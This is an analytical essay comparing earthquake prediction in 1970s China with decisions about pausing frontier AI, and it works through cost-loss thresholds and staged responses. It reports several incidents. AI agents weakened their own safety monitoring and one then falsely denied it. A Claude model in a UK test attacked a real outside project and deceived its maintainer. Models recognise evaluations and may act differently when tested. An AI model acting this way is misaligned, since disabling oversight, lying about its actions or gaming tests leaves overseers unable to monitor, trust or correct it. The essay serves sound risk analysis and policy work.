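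Publishing these cases is useful, and China's earthquake programme kept no national count of its misses. But readers can't work out a rate from 19 cases unless OpenAI also publishes how many tasks its agents completed without trouble. The cases cluster in May and June, which might mean that agents have behaved better since the summer, or that OpenAI takes months to find, investigate and publish a case. Stronger monitoring could also raise the count while behaviour improves, just as Liaoning's reports of anomalies rose after the province recruited more observers.

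Two cases disclosed on 20 October were more worrying. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence in finishing a task, but acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation. Even if the cause was benign, weakened monitoring is a problem if the company relies on it to notice the next warning sign.

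### The British test incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Its staff had given the model internet access and switched off its usual cyber safeguards. During the test, the model attacked a real software project outside the test and tried to deceive the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

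The obvious innocent explanation, that the model mistook a real target for part of an exercise, does not explain its behaviour well. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, describes the institute's replays of the scenario. Telling the model that the target was real and unrelated to the test did not make attacks less frequent. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. However, a model in a replay may still doubt what it is told.

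Anthropic's own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published the same month, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The safeguards Anthropic relies on were off during the test, so the incident doesn't directly contradict what the company told Axios in August. But it shows that the model could behave this way without those safeguards, which makes it very important that they work.

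The public response was to investigate, which produced better evidence than a pause alone could have. Researchers can repeat a test on a model many times and change one detail at a time, while seismologists could not rerun the morning of 4 February 1975 without the foreshocks. Newer Claude models also attacked less often in the replays, but their output more often described the situation as a test, so some of the improvement may disappear against a real target.

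## How far does the comparison between earthquakes and AI hold?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Haicheng or Tangshan with a decision to pause AI. The closest is *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley*, in which the blogger elmerdata compares AI with earthquakes in general. elmerdata asks whether decades on top of active faults have taught California's technology companies to acknowledge a terrible risk, reduce it where they can and carry on working. elmerdata doesn't claim to have proved this, and thinks competition between companies probably explains more. The comparison with Haicheng and Tangshan is therefore untested, and it fails in several ways that matter when deciding whether to pause AI.

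### A pause can remove the danger or only delay it

Evacuating Haicheng had no effect on the fault. As elmerdata points out, studying frontier models generally makes them more capable, whereas studying a fault doesn't make it stronger. AI developers are partly creating the danger they measure, so they can stop creating it. With earthquakes, people have that option only when they cause the shaking, for example by pumping fluid underground.

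However, stopping may only delay the harm. If a company halts training for a month, changes nothing and resumes the same run, people are safer for that month and then face the same risk as before. People may be worse off if a careless rival has caught up in the meantime.

The cost-loss rule can allow for this. Suppose a pause costs $100 million and the feared harm would cost $10 billion. If the pause were certain to prevent the harm permanently, it would be worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeded 1 percent. If it had only a one in ten chance of preventing the harm, the avoidable loss would fall to $1 billion and the threshold would rise to 10 percent. A developer with no plan for using the time therefore needs a much stronger warning sign to justify stopping.

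### An alarm with no natural end

The Haicheng earthquake came about nine hours after the province telephoned its instructions, and everyone then knew the warning had been right. If no earthquake had come, the danger would have faded with the foreshocks, and the cold would soon have driven people indoors anyway.

A dangerous model doesn't become safer by sitting unused on a server. Somebody has to decide when to end the pause, and may end it because a test result looks better, a deadline has passed or the company needs the revenue. OpenAI, for example, lifted only part of its August 2026 pause after two weeks. Ending an industry-wide halt well would be even harder. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* notes that it is unclear who would agree to a temporary ban, what it would cover, how anyone would enforce it, or whether it would give researchers enough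 time to work out how to control AI.

Kumamoto may be a better model than Haicheng. Seismologists there identified the dangerous section of the fault seven years before the earthquake but could give no date. People could have strengthened many houses in that time, but they couldn't have lived outdoors throughout. Similarly, a warning about AI with no date is a better argument for security and monitoring that a company can keep up indefinitely than for a halt that it can't sustain.

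### Money and rivals

Liaoning's officials had economic reasons to ignore the foreshocks, and the steelworks at Anshan kept running. But unlike the fault, which made nobody any money, a potentially dangerous AI model earns money for its developer, and many of the developer's staff own shares. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to disclose their risks to investors before selling shares to the public.

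That month a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This matters because critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). A financial interest can therefore lead someone to overstate or understate the danger, so an outsider can't correct for it just by assuming that the danger is greater than the company admits.

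Politics distorted the Chinese programme. Premier Zhou had ordered the seismologists to predict earthquakes, so they had good reason to report success. Foreign scientists wanted to know more about Haicheng, but the seismologist Susan Hough told Science Friday that in the political situation of the time "they weren’t going to get detailed data to evaluate". Outsiders who want to judge an AI company's warning signs often lack the data too, though usually for commercial reasons.

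Competition between AI companies has no real counterpart in 1975. When Yingkou County moved people outdoors, it didn't make an earthquake in Haicheng County more likely. According to Axios, AI companies can either slow down and fall behind or press ahead and risk a loss of control. A developer that stops alone may leave the lead to a less careful rival, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause.

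### Many small incidents and no catastrophe

Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes happen partly by counting small ones, because a known rule links the two. Nobody has found such a rule for AI incidents. The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Its page *Will there be warning shots?* says that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. If that is right, even a perfect record of small incidents would reveal little about the worst ones.

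The absence of AI catastrophes isn't very informative either. People have used chatbots widely for about four years without a catastrophe of the kind that the safety frameworks describe. If catastrophes came at a steady average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e^(−4r), which falls to 5 percent when r is 0.75. So four years without a catastrophe are strong evidence only against average rates of at least three every four years. The rate is also unlikely to be steady, since the models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2022, whereas the San Andreas fault has changed very little since 1857.

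Catalogues of AI incidents also mix events with warnings. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) classifies Coxon's resignation as an "AI Hazard", a category for plausible future harm. The label is sensible, but anyone estimating a base rate from these catalogues would first have to remove such entries.

Without a base rate, people rely on judgement. elmerdata collects several estimates. In a forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3 percent. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 10 percent. The questions differ slightly, but the highest estimate is about 26 times the lowest, a smaller gap than the factor of 45 between two forecasts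 for L'Aquila. However, seismologists can test their methods on the next hundred swarms, while the tournament's participants argued for months without agreeing.

Developers look for precursor capabilities, lesser abilities that they expect a model to show before it has dangerous ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that the gap between the two should leave time to add safeguards. But the gap may be shorter than expected, or the dangerous ability may arrive without the expected precursor. The second case would be like the Tangshan earthquake, which had no foreshocks.

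### Models that recognise a test

Testing an AI model can change the behaviour the test is supposed to measure, whereas monitoring a fault does not change how the fault behaves. At Haicheng, having more observers led to more reports of anomalies but did not affect the fault.

The evidence that models can recognise tests has grown since 2025. According to the research review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that models can often tell when someone is testing them, and Chaudhary and colleagues found that larger models are better at it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well frontier models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it studied distinguished tests from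 real use somewhere in their internal processing. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model's output so often mentioned being tested.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Nayan and colleagues found in 2026 that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are being tested. In the British institute's replays, telling the model that its target was real also did not make attacks less frequent. But some experiments show that a model's answers can depend on how it expects its developers to use them.

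Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and passes every harmless one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1.1 percent. Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test half the time and then behave well. The test catches only 45 percent of them, and a model that passes still has a 5.8 percent chance of being dangerous. A developer that pauses when the chance of danger is above 3 percent would go ahead in both cases, unless it knew how often dangerous models recognised the test.

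One partial remedy is to adjust a model's internal activity so that it behaves during a test as it does with real users. Hua and colleagues (2025) did this with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that this requires access to the model's internals, which many outside evaluators don't have.

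### Why a shared signal matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI and co-wrote the 2025 book, argued in the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017) that people may not act on a warning sign even when it is good evidence. In his view, they also want to know that others will think it reasonable to act.

Yudkowsky relies on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky interprets this to mean that people hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. Visible smoke is better evidence of a fire than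 an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears an alarm and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In an essay about when to start making AI safe, Yudkowsky predicted that every sign of AGI's approach would be open to argument until it arrived. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how far off it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky's argument also applies to pausing. A company that stops alone over a debatable test result risks looking foolish as well as losing money.

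The morning of 4 February 1975 fits this account well. Provincial seismologists had already warned the party during the night, but residents became much more willing to go outside after the morning's largest foreshock. A single shock of that size is very rarely followed by an earthquake as large as Haicheng's. But everyone had felt it, so a family that moved its bedding into the yard did not have to justify this to the neighbours. At Tangshan, the signs were readings in the logs of scattered stations, and people in the city felt nothing beforehand.

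Probabilities alone seem to have much less effect. In an experiment that elmerdata cites, Nakayachi, Johnson and Koketsu (2018) told 750 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area that the chance of a major earthquake was 20 percent or 70 percent, or implied that it was certain. The figure did not change how risky people thought their situation was or whether they intended to prepare.

Qinglong counts against the pessimistic half of Yudkowsky's argument. The county had no foreshocks, and its only warnings were a disputed forecast and restless behavior by some weasels. Its leaders created a shared signal themselves by making announcements over loudspeakers and having a party secretary sleep in a tent. A government could perhaps create one for AI by announcing in advance which findings would count as an alarm. But no government has authority over all the companies building frontier AI, the way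 one party committee in Qinglong had authority over everyone who needed to move.

### Would smaller accidents come first?

Many people who worry about AI expect that smaller disasters will come before a very big one and will persuade everyone to act. There are good reasons to expect the smaller disasters, since developers release flawed systems to millions of users, and a system prone to harmful behaviour will probably misbehave clumsily before it can do so competently. Governments also find it easier to regulate after a demonstrated failure. The Xingtai earthquakes of 1966 prompted China to start its earthquake prediction programme.

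Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, calls this hope a fantasy and argues that "Regulation cannot be written in blood alone." *If Anyone Builds It* gives several reasons to doubt it. By August 2025, models had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory settings, and the public had responded with "a collective shrug". There was a reason to dismiss each case, such as a contrived experiment. After a real disaster, companies might argue that the remedy was a more capable model. Scientists still debate whether a laboratory accident caused the COVID-19 pandemic, but research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted.

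The website also compares AI with aviation, where investigators of a crash can usually find out what failed and engineers can fix it. AI developers mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare, without knowing what caused it. If so, they would learn less from small accidents than aircraft designers learned from crashes. China's response to the Xingtai earthquake is also a warning, because the country put its effort into prediction and Tangshan's brick buildings were still unsafe ten years later.

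### What happened in 2026

People inside the AI industry were the first to act on the incidents of July 2026, much as specialists at Haicheng had acted on shocks that nobody else could feel. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. OpenAI paused some of its training in August.

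In September, the wider public reacted to Coxon's resignation. The post announcing it had more than 100 million views within days. A similar post by Mrinank Sharma, also of Anthropic, had received about a million in its first two days that February. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on legislation to pause AI development.

This seems to support the fire-alarm argument, since the post contained little new evidence and spread partly because everyone could see that everyone else was reading it. Yudkowsky had predicted that any general panic would come by coincidence and would not track the real danger. Lichtenberg makes a related point about "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning or a false one, so 100 million views are not evidence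 that Coxon was right.

But the accidents probably helped. The advocacy group Public Citizen says Coxon had cited recent cases of AI systems getting into outside computers. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the Hugging Face incident and other events of the year had already prepared people to react to Coxon's post. Sharma's post came before those incidents and Coxon's came after, which fits Lambert's explanation.

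This isn't a clean test, because any of several other changes might explain the difference in reach. Lichtenberg reports that American opinion turned against new data centres in February and March. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal.

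Later polls found widespread concern. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. Both polls came after the resignation, so they can't show how much it changed people's minds. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

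Some political action followed. Six AI companies reached an accord with the White House in October, and the November midterm elections favoured candidates who backed regulation, according to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. President Trump opposed a slowdown because of competition with China. Interconnects expresses doubt that the companies will remain cautious under financial pressure. No general pause had begun by early December.

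Even a perfect warning about AI would help people less than the morning's shock helped the people of Haicheng. A family there could make itself safer by going out into the yard, whatever the neighbours or the province decided. Someone frightened by Coxon's post can't escape the danger by moving, and can reduce it only by persuading a company or a government to act.

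## How could a threshold for pausing AI be set?

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to stop training its next model for three months. To use invented figures, the pause would cost $5 billion, and the catastrophe the company fears would do $1 trillion of damage. Under the cost-loss rule used earlier for evacuations, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above the cost of the pause divided by the loss it would avoid. If the pause would prevent half the loss on average, the threshold is

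$5 billion ÷ (0.5 × $1,000 billion) = 1 percent

If it would prevent only 5 percent of the loss, the threshold is

$5 billion ÷ (0.05 × $1,000 billion) = 10 percent

A company facing a 3 percent chance of catastrophe should therefore pause in the first case and continue in the second, although the warning sign is the same. How the company would use the three months matters as much as the sign. If the pause would prevent less than 0.5 percent of the loss, it isn't worth $5 billion even when the catastrophe is certain, and the company needs a different response.

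The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A company can't lose more than it owns. If the company and its shareholders would bear only $100 billion of the damage in the first case, the company's own threshold would be 10 percent instead of 1 percent. At a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, continuing would then be better for the company but worse for the public. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to set the threshold.

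### What the company does with the time

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) infers a figure from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group's worked example gives full-speed development a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which strict outside safety reviews would cut to about 40 percent. Gan treats those reviews as equivalent to a year's pause at the start, and calculates that a month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger.

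The table applies this figure to the three-month pause, on the assumptions that the company later resumes at the pace it would otherwise have followed and that removing a given share of the danger prevents the same share of the loss.

| What happens during the pause | Later danger removed | Threshold for pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for building stronger models goes to safety research | 43% | 1.2% |
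| Safety research continues at its usual level | 23% | 2.2% |
| All computing power goes to serving customers | 12% | 4.1% |

The last pause still removes some danger because Gan assumes that half of what a company normally learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, such as what staff learn by watching how customers use existing models. But all these figures depend on one group's judgement. If safety research were only a tenth as productive as Gan's figure, even the best of the three pauses would remove only about 5 percent of the danger, and its threshold would be about 9 percent.

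The value of a pause also depends on when it starts. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything in 18 months. Pausing for safety research is most valuable at the start, when the existing model is fairly harmless and most of the danger lies ahead. By about month 16, if safety research continues at its usual level, a pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is dangerous to keep running and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. The best time to pause can be later than the start if stronger models help with safety research and older findings go out of date. If research is three times as productive by the end, and half of early knowledge is lost along the way, the best start for a year-long pause is around month 9.

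A pause that teaches nobody anything can still change the chance of catastrophe if computing power keeps growing, because the company later moves through the most dangerous stages faster. In the scenario, an early year-long pause of this kind lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, while one that starts after month 13 raises it. The early benefit could disappear if rushing to catch up is itself dangerous, which is a common objection to pauses.

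### How uncertain figures change the answer

Each figure in the original example is open to dispute. The next table changes one at a time, starting from the 1 percent threshold.

| Figure | More favourable to pausing | Less favourable to pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the pause | $2 billion: 0.4% | $20 billion: 4% |
| Loss from the catastrophe | $10 trillion: 0.1% | $200 billion: 5% |
| Share of the loss prevented | 90%: 0.6% | 5%: 10% |

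The threshold is about one in 4,500 if all three figures are favourable to pausing, but if all three are unfavourable, no probability is high enough to justify a pause. Two reasonable people could therefore agree completely about a warning sign and still disagree about whether to pause. A company can't do much about the size of the catastrophe, but by planning how to use a pause, it can raise the share of the loss that the pause would prevent.

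A company that is unsure what share of the loss a pause would prevent should average the possible shares first, then calculate the threshold. Suppose it thinks a pause is equally likely to prevent 50 percent or 5 percent of the loss. The average share is 27.5 percent, which gives a threshold of 1.8 percent. Averaging the separate thresholds for the two shares, which are 1 percent and 10 percent, would wrongly give 5.5 percent.

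The same example shows what planning is worth. If the chance of catastrophe is 1.5 percent, below the 1.8 percent threshold, the company should carry on. But suppose its researchers could find out in advance whether they would have useful work to do during a pause. If they learned that a pause would prevent half the loss, its expected net benefit would be 0.015 × $500 billion − $5 billion, or $2.5 billion. There is an even chance that they would learn this, so the company should be willing to pay up to $1.25 billion for the planning.

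### A staged response

Many warning signs will suggest a chance of catastrophe well below 1 percent, so a company also needs cheaper measures. Suppose that restricting a model's permissions for a week costs $20 million and prevents 1 percent of the loss, while delaying its release for a month costs $500 million and prevents 10 percent. Restricting permissions is then worthwhile above a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe. Moving from restricted permissions to a delayed release is worthwhile above about 0.5 percent, and moving from a delayed release to the full pause is worthwhile above about 1.1 percent.

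A staged response could look like this.

| Sign | Measure | Who may order it | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Protect models from theft, monitor their use, rehearse a pause plan, and strengthen likely targets such as power grids | Companies and governments, as routine | Permanently | Nothing |
| One unexplained result, such as a model falsely reporting what it did | Restrict the model's permissions, save the evidence and repeat the test | The staff running the test | One week | An ordinary explanation that holds up in a repeat test |
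| The result recurs, or a different kind of test also suggests danger | Delay release and wider internal use, and tell other developers and a government testing body | The company's head of safety | One month | Outside testers accept the explanation or the new safeguards |
| An estimated chance of catastrophe above about 1 percent, with a plan that could prevent much of the loss | Stop training the model and move people and computers onto the problem | The company's board or a regulator, either acting alone | Three months | The model passes tests chosen at the start, or the company abandons it |
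| Similar signs at several companies, or serious harm outside a test | Stop all training above an agreed size | Governments acting together | Six months, renewable | Inspectors confirm that agreed safeguards work at every company |

The pause plan follows the example of Cao Xianqing, who stocked food and winter clothing before the Haicheng earthquake. A company that stops training before deciding what to investigate will waste part of an expensive pause.

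In the table, the staff running a test can restrict a model without permission. This rule follows the example of Qinglong, whose leaders acted in time for the Tangshan earthquake in July 1976 while the State Seismological Bureau's leaders were still preparing. But quick action can also be a mistake, as in Sichuan's false alarm that June, so junior staff can take only measures that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse.

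Developers would share their results, because nobody before the Tangshan earthquake had all the readings in one place. If three companies each see one model misreport its work, each may dismiss it as a quirk, while someone with all three reports would probably investigate. Pooled results could still miss a danger, since even a complete map of the anomalies would not have singled out Tangshan.

Companies should also log every restriction and delay, with its outcome, along with the tests that found nothing. China had no national count of false alarms, so nobody there could tell how much a new earthquake warning meant. A log can help the next team that sees a particular sign by showing how often that sign turns out to have an innocent explanation, although it can't give the probability of an AI catastrophe, since none has happened.

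Some protection must work without any warning sign. Tangshan had no foreshocks, but stronger buildings would still have saved many of its people. AI now runs parts of systems people depend on every day, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. A water company is safer if its staff can still run the pumps by hand, whether or not the AI's developer notices a fault in the model.

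The time limits replace the natural end that an earthquake alarm has. After three months, the company should have to make a decision and publish it. Training should not restart automatically, or a company could simply wait out the pause.

### What should trigger a pause

The full pause in the table requires a risk estimate, which is the hardest part to supply. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries set such limits. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one in 10,000 chance of dying per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further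 would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This is stricter than the cost-loss rule. If companies had to accept costs of up to three times the benefit, the company in the first example would have to pause at 0.33 percent instead of 1 percent.

Even industries with long records of failures set very different limits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, acceptable rates range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Risk estimates for AI are far less reliable, so Koessler and colleagues advised companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and to use risk thresholds to help set them. They also warned that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to divide a danger into steps and have a different assessor estimate each. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a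 pathogen, and another how much it helps with releasing it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies had mostly not taken this advice by December 2025. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that outside assessors hold each company to a limit of 1 percent existential risk per month, which Gan uses as a starting point. A company at that limit for 30 months would run a 26 percent chance of catastrophe, and three such companies together would run a chance of nearly 60 percent. Any risk threshold therefore has to state the period it covers and whether it applies to one company or the whole industry.

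A threshold based on what a model can do avoids the need to estimate the probability of a disaster. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments by developers that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, they will delay until certain protections are in place. In his example, the "tripwire" is the ability to advise a malicious novice so well that the person has a substantial chance, perhaps over 10 percent, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody can safely test for that ability directly, so developers use easier tests and should act before a model reaches the tripwire. Acting early will cause some false alarms, but it allows for tests that miss part of what a model can do.

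Karnofsky expected industry standards and outside audits to become more important within one to two years, with regulation possible soon afterwards. He was partly right, since European and Californian law now refers to companies' frameworks, but the companies still largely set their own thresholds. He also wrote that voluntary commitments would not stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities, and suggested an exception if a less careful rival was close to overtaking the company. In 2026 this exception became more important than the rule, when Anthropic, with Karnofsky's support, dropped its promise to pause.

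In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer to limit computing power, because tests for dangerous abilities can't find dangers that nobody has thought of. Inspectors can count the calculations used in training, even before the model exists. Under this proposal, governments would track advanced chips, license their use, and build limits into the hardware so that nobody could train a model above an agreed size. Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power, so an expert panel would keep lowering the limit.

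No global system sets a threshold for pausing AI. The EU uses an amount of computing power to decide which models need closer scrutiny, not which ones to forbid, and the American order that used a similar figure is no longer in force. Computing power is also a crude warning sign. It identifies a large group of possibly dangerous models without showing which ones are harmful, much as an annual earthquake map marks a large area of possible danger. A computing threshold for training would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had already trained the models involved.

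*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a milder version that does not depend on a warning sign or test result. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and research into stronger models would use no more than 15 percent of that power. Larsen and Dean estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by about a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover unless governments use it to agree on something more durable.

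The proposals so far barely cover what happens when one company sees a warning sign and its rivals do not. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing". A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause and notify the others, who would pause similar work until all had suitable safeguards. Developers could do this voluntarily, by contract, through a shared auditor or because the law required it. Competition law is one obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel.

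Three years later, OpenAI paused some of its training, but its rivals did not. A month earlier, the employees' open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures, had said that the world still lacked the tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. In September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) gives experts' assessments of the proposal.

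In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would put less weight on triggers. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to build resilience to harm, which they call the most neglected defence. They accept that slowing down can gain valuable time but object to making the status quo a goal in itself. Their argument resembles the one for reinforcing schools after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake.

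Resilience can be expensive. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it, five times the cost of the example's pause. Spending that much to reduce a $1 trillion loss by a tenth would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe while the protection lasts were above 25 percent. But the protection lasts much longer than a pause, and a 1 percent chance every three months adds up to about 33 percent over ten years. Better hospitals and computer security would also help against ordinary epidemics and criminals, so the real threshold is probably much lower than 25 percent.

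### The case for a low threshold

The main reason to pause readily is that an unnecessary pause does much less harm than failing to pause before a catastrophe. In the first example, an unnecessary pause wastes $5 billion, while failing to pause loses $500 billion that the company could have saved. At the 1 percent threshold, 99 unnecessary pauses for each necessary one would be acceptable.

This argument has a practical problem, because one hundred three-month pauses in a row would take 25 years. A town can evacuate several times and live normally in between, but a company that found a worrying sign every quarter would never train another model. If signs are that common, the company either has a persistent problem that a short pause won't solve or is using a poor warning sign. The log of false alarms would help the company tell which.

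A second argument is that stopping takes time. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives the example of a driver approaching a cliff, who should brake before reaching the edge because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover criticises plans that let a company continue until outside auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing argument of that kind for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under commercial pressure might approve dangerous models. The outside testers in the staged response could do the same. Choosing the tests before the pause starts would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

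Others think the warning signs have already appeared. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a 2025 forum post, asks what people in 2020 would have named as reasons to pause. It suggests deceptive or misaligned behaviour as one, and notes that models have since shown it or come close. It concludes that companies should act as if they had promised in 2020 to pause if such behaviour appeared.

People in 2020 might have chosen a sign as poor as Magic's coding score. But if a company replaces every sign once a model shows it, the company will never have to act. A fair compromise would be to let companies retire a sign only if they publish evidence that it was misleading, such as a long record of harmless cases.

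### The case for a high threshold

A pause delays AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a three-month delay cost patients and other users $20 billion on top of the company's $5 billion, the threshold in the first example would rise from 1 to 5 percent.

How much people would lose depends on what stops. Pausing the training of a new model leaves the existing ones in use, and the company can give customers some of the computing power it frees. In an example from Larsen and Dean, moving computing power away from research on stronger models raises customers' share of that power from 19 to 51 percent. Under Gan's cheapest way to meet a risk limit, if safety research is as productive as assumed, customers lose only about 4 percent of the value of AI services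 over five years, but about half of their value over the first two years. A later cure would not help someone who died in the meantime, so this objection remains serious even when the average loss is small.

Amodei also argued in that essay that companies must slow down so that work on the risks can keep up. He did not mean a full stop. On 30 November he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, because of its benefits, and because he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is an if-then commitment without a tripwire, since he did not say what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

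*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) disagrees and argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If so, a three-month pause would achieve little on its own, and the 10 percent threshold in the opening example may be closer to correct than the 1 percent one. The argument for pausing would then depend mostly on whether it makes an agreement more likely.

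The danger from rivals is easier to judge for a short pause. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest competitor, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The leader would therefore probably keep its lead through a three-month pause, but might lose it after several in a row. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This does not help an American company whose main rival is also American, so a joint pause is more useful in that case.

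The last objection is that unnecessary pauses reduce trust. If each one made staff, investors and the public less willing to support the next, and the company valued that lost support at another $5 billion, the threshold in the first example would double to 2 percent. Rikuzentakata's survey is mildly reassuring, since support for Japan's earthquake advisories continued after two false alarms. But following those advisories meant checking supplies, while an AI pause would mean giving up three months' work.

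Breaking a promise to pause also damages trust, as Anthropic found. A company might lose less trust either way if it published its estimate of the risk each time it paused. If it announced a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, people would know from the start that a catastrophe was unlikely even without a pause.
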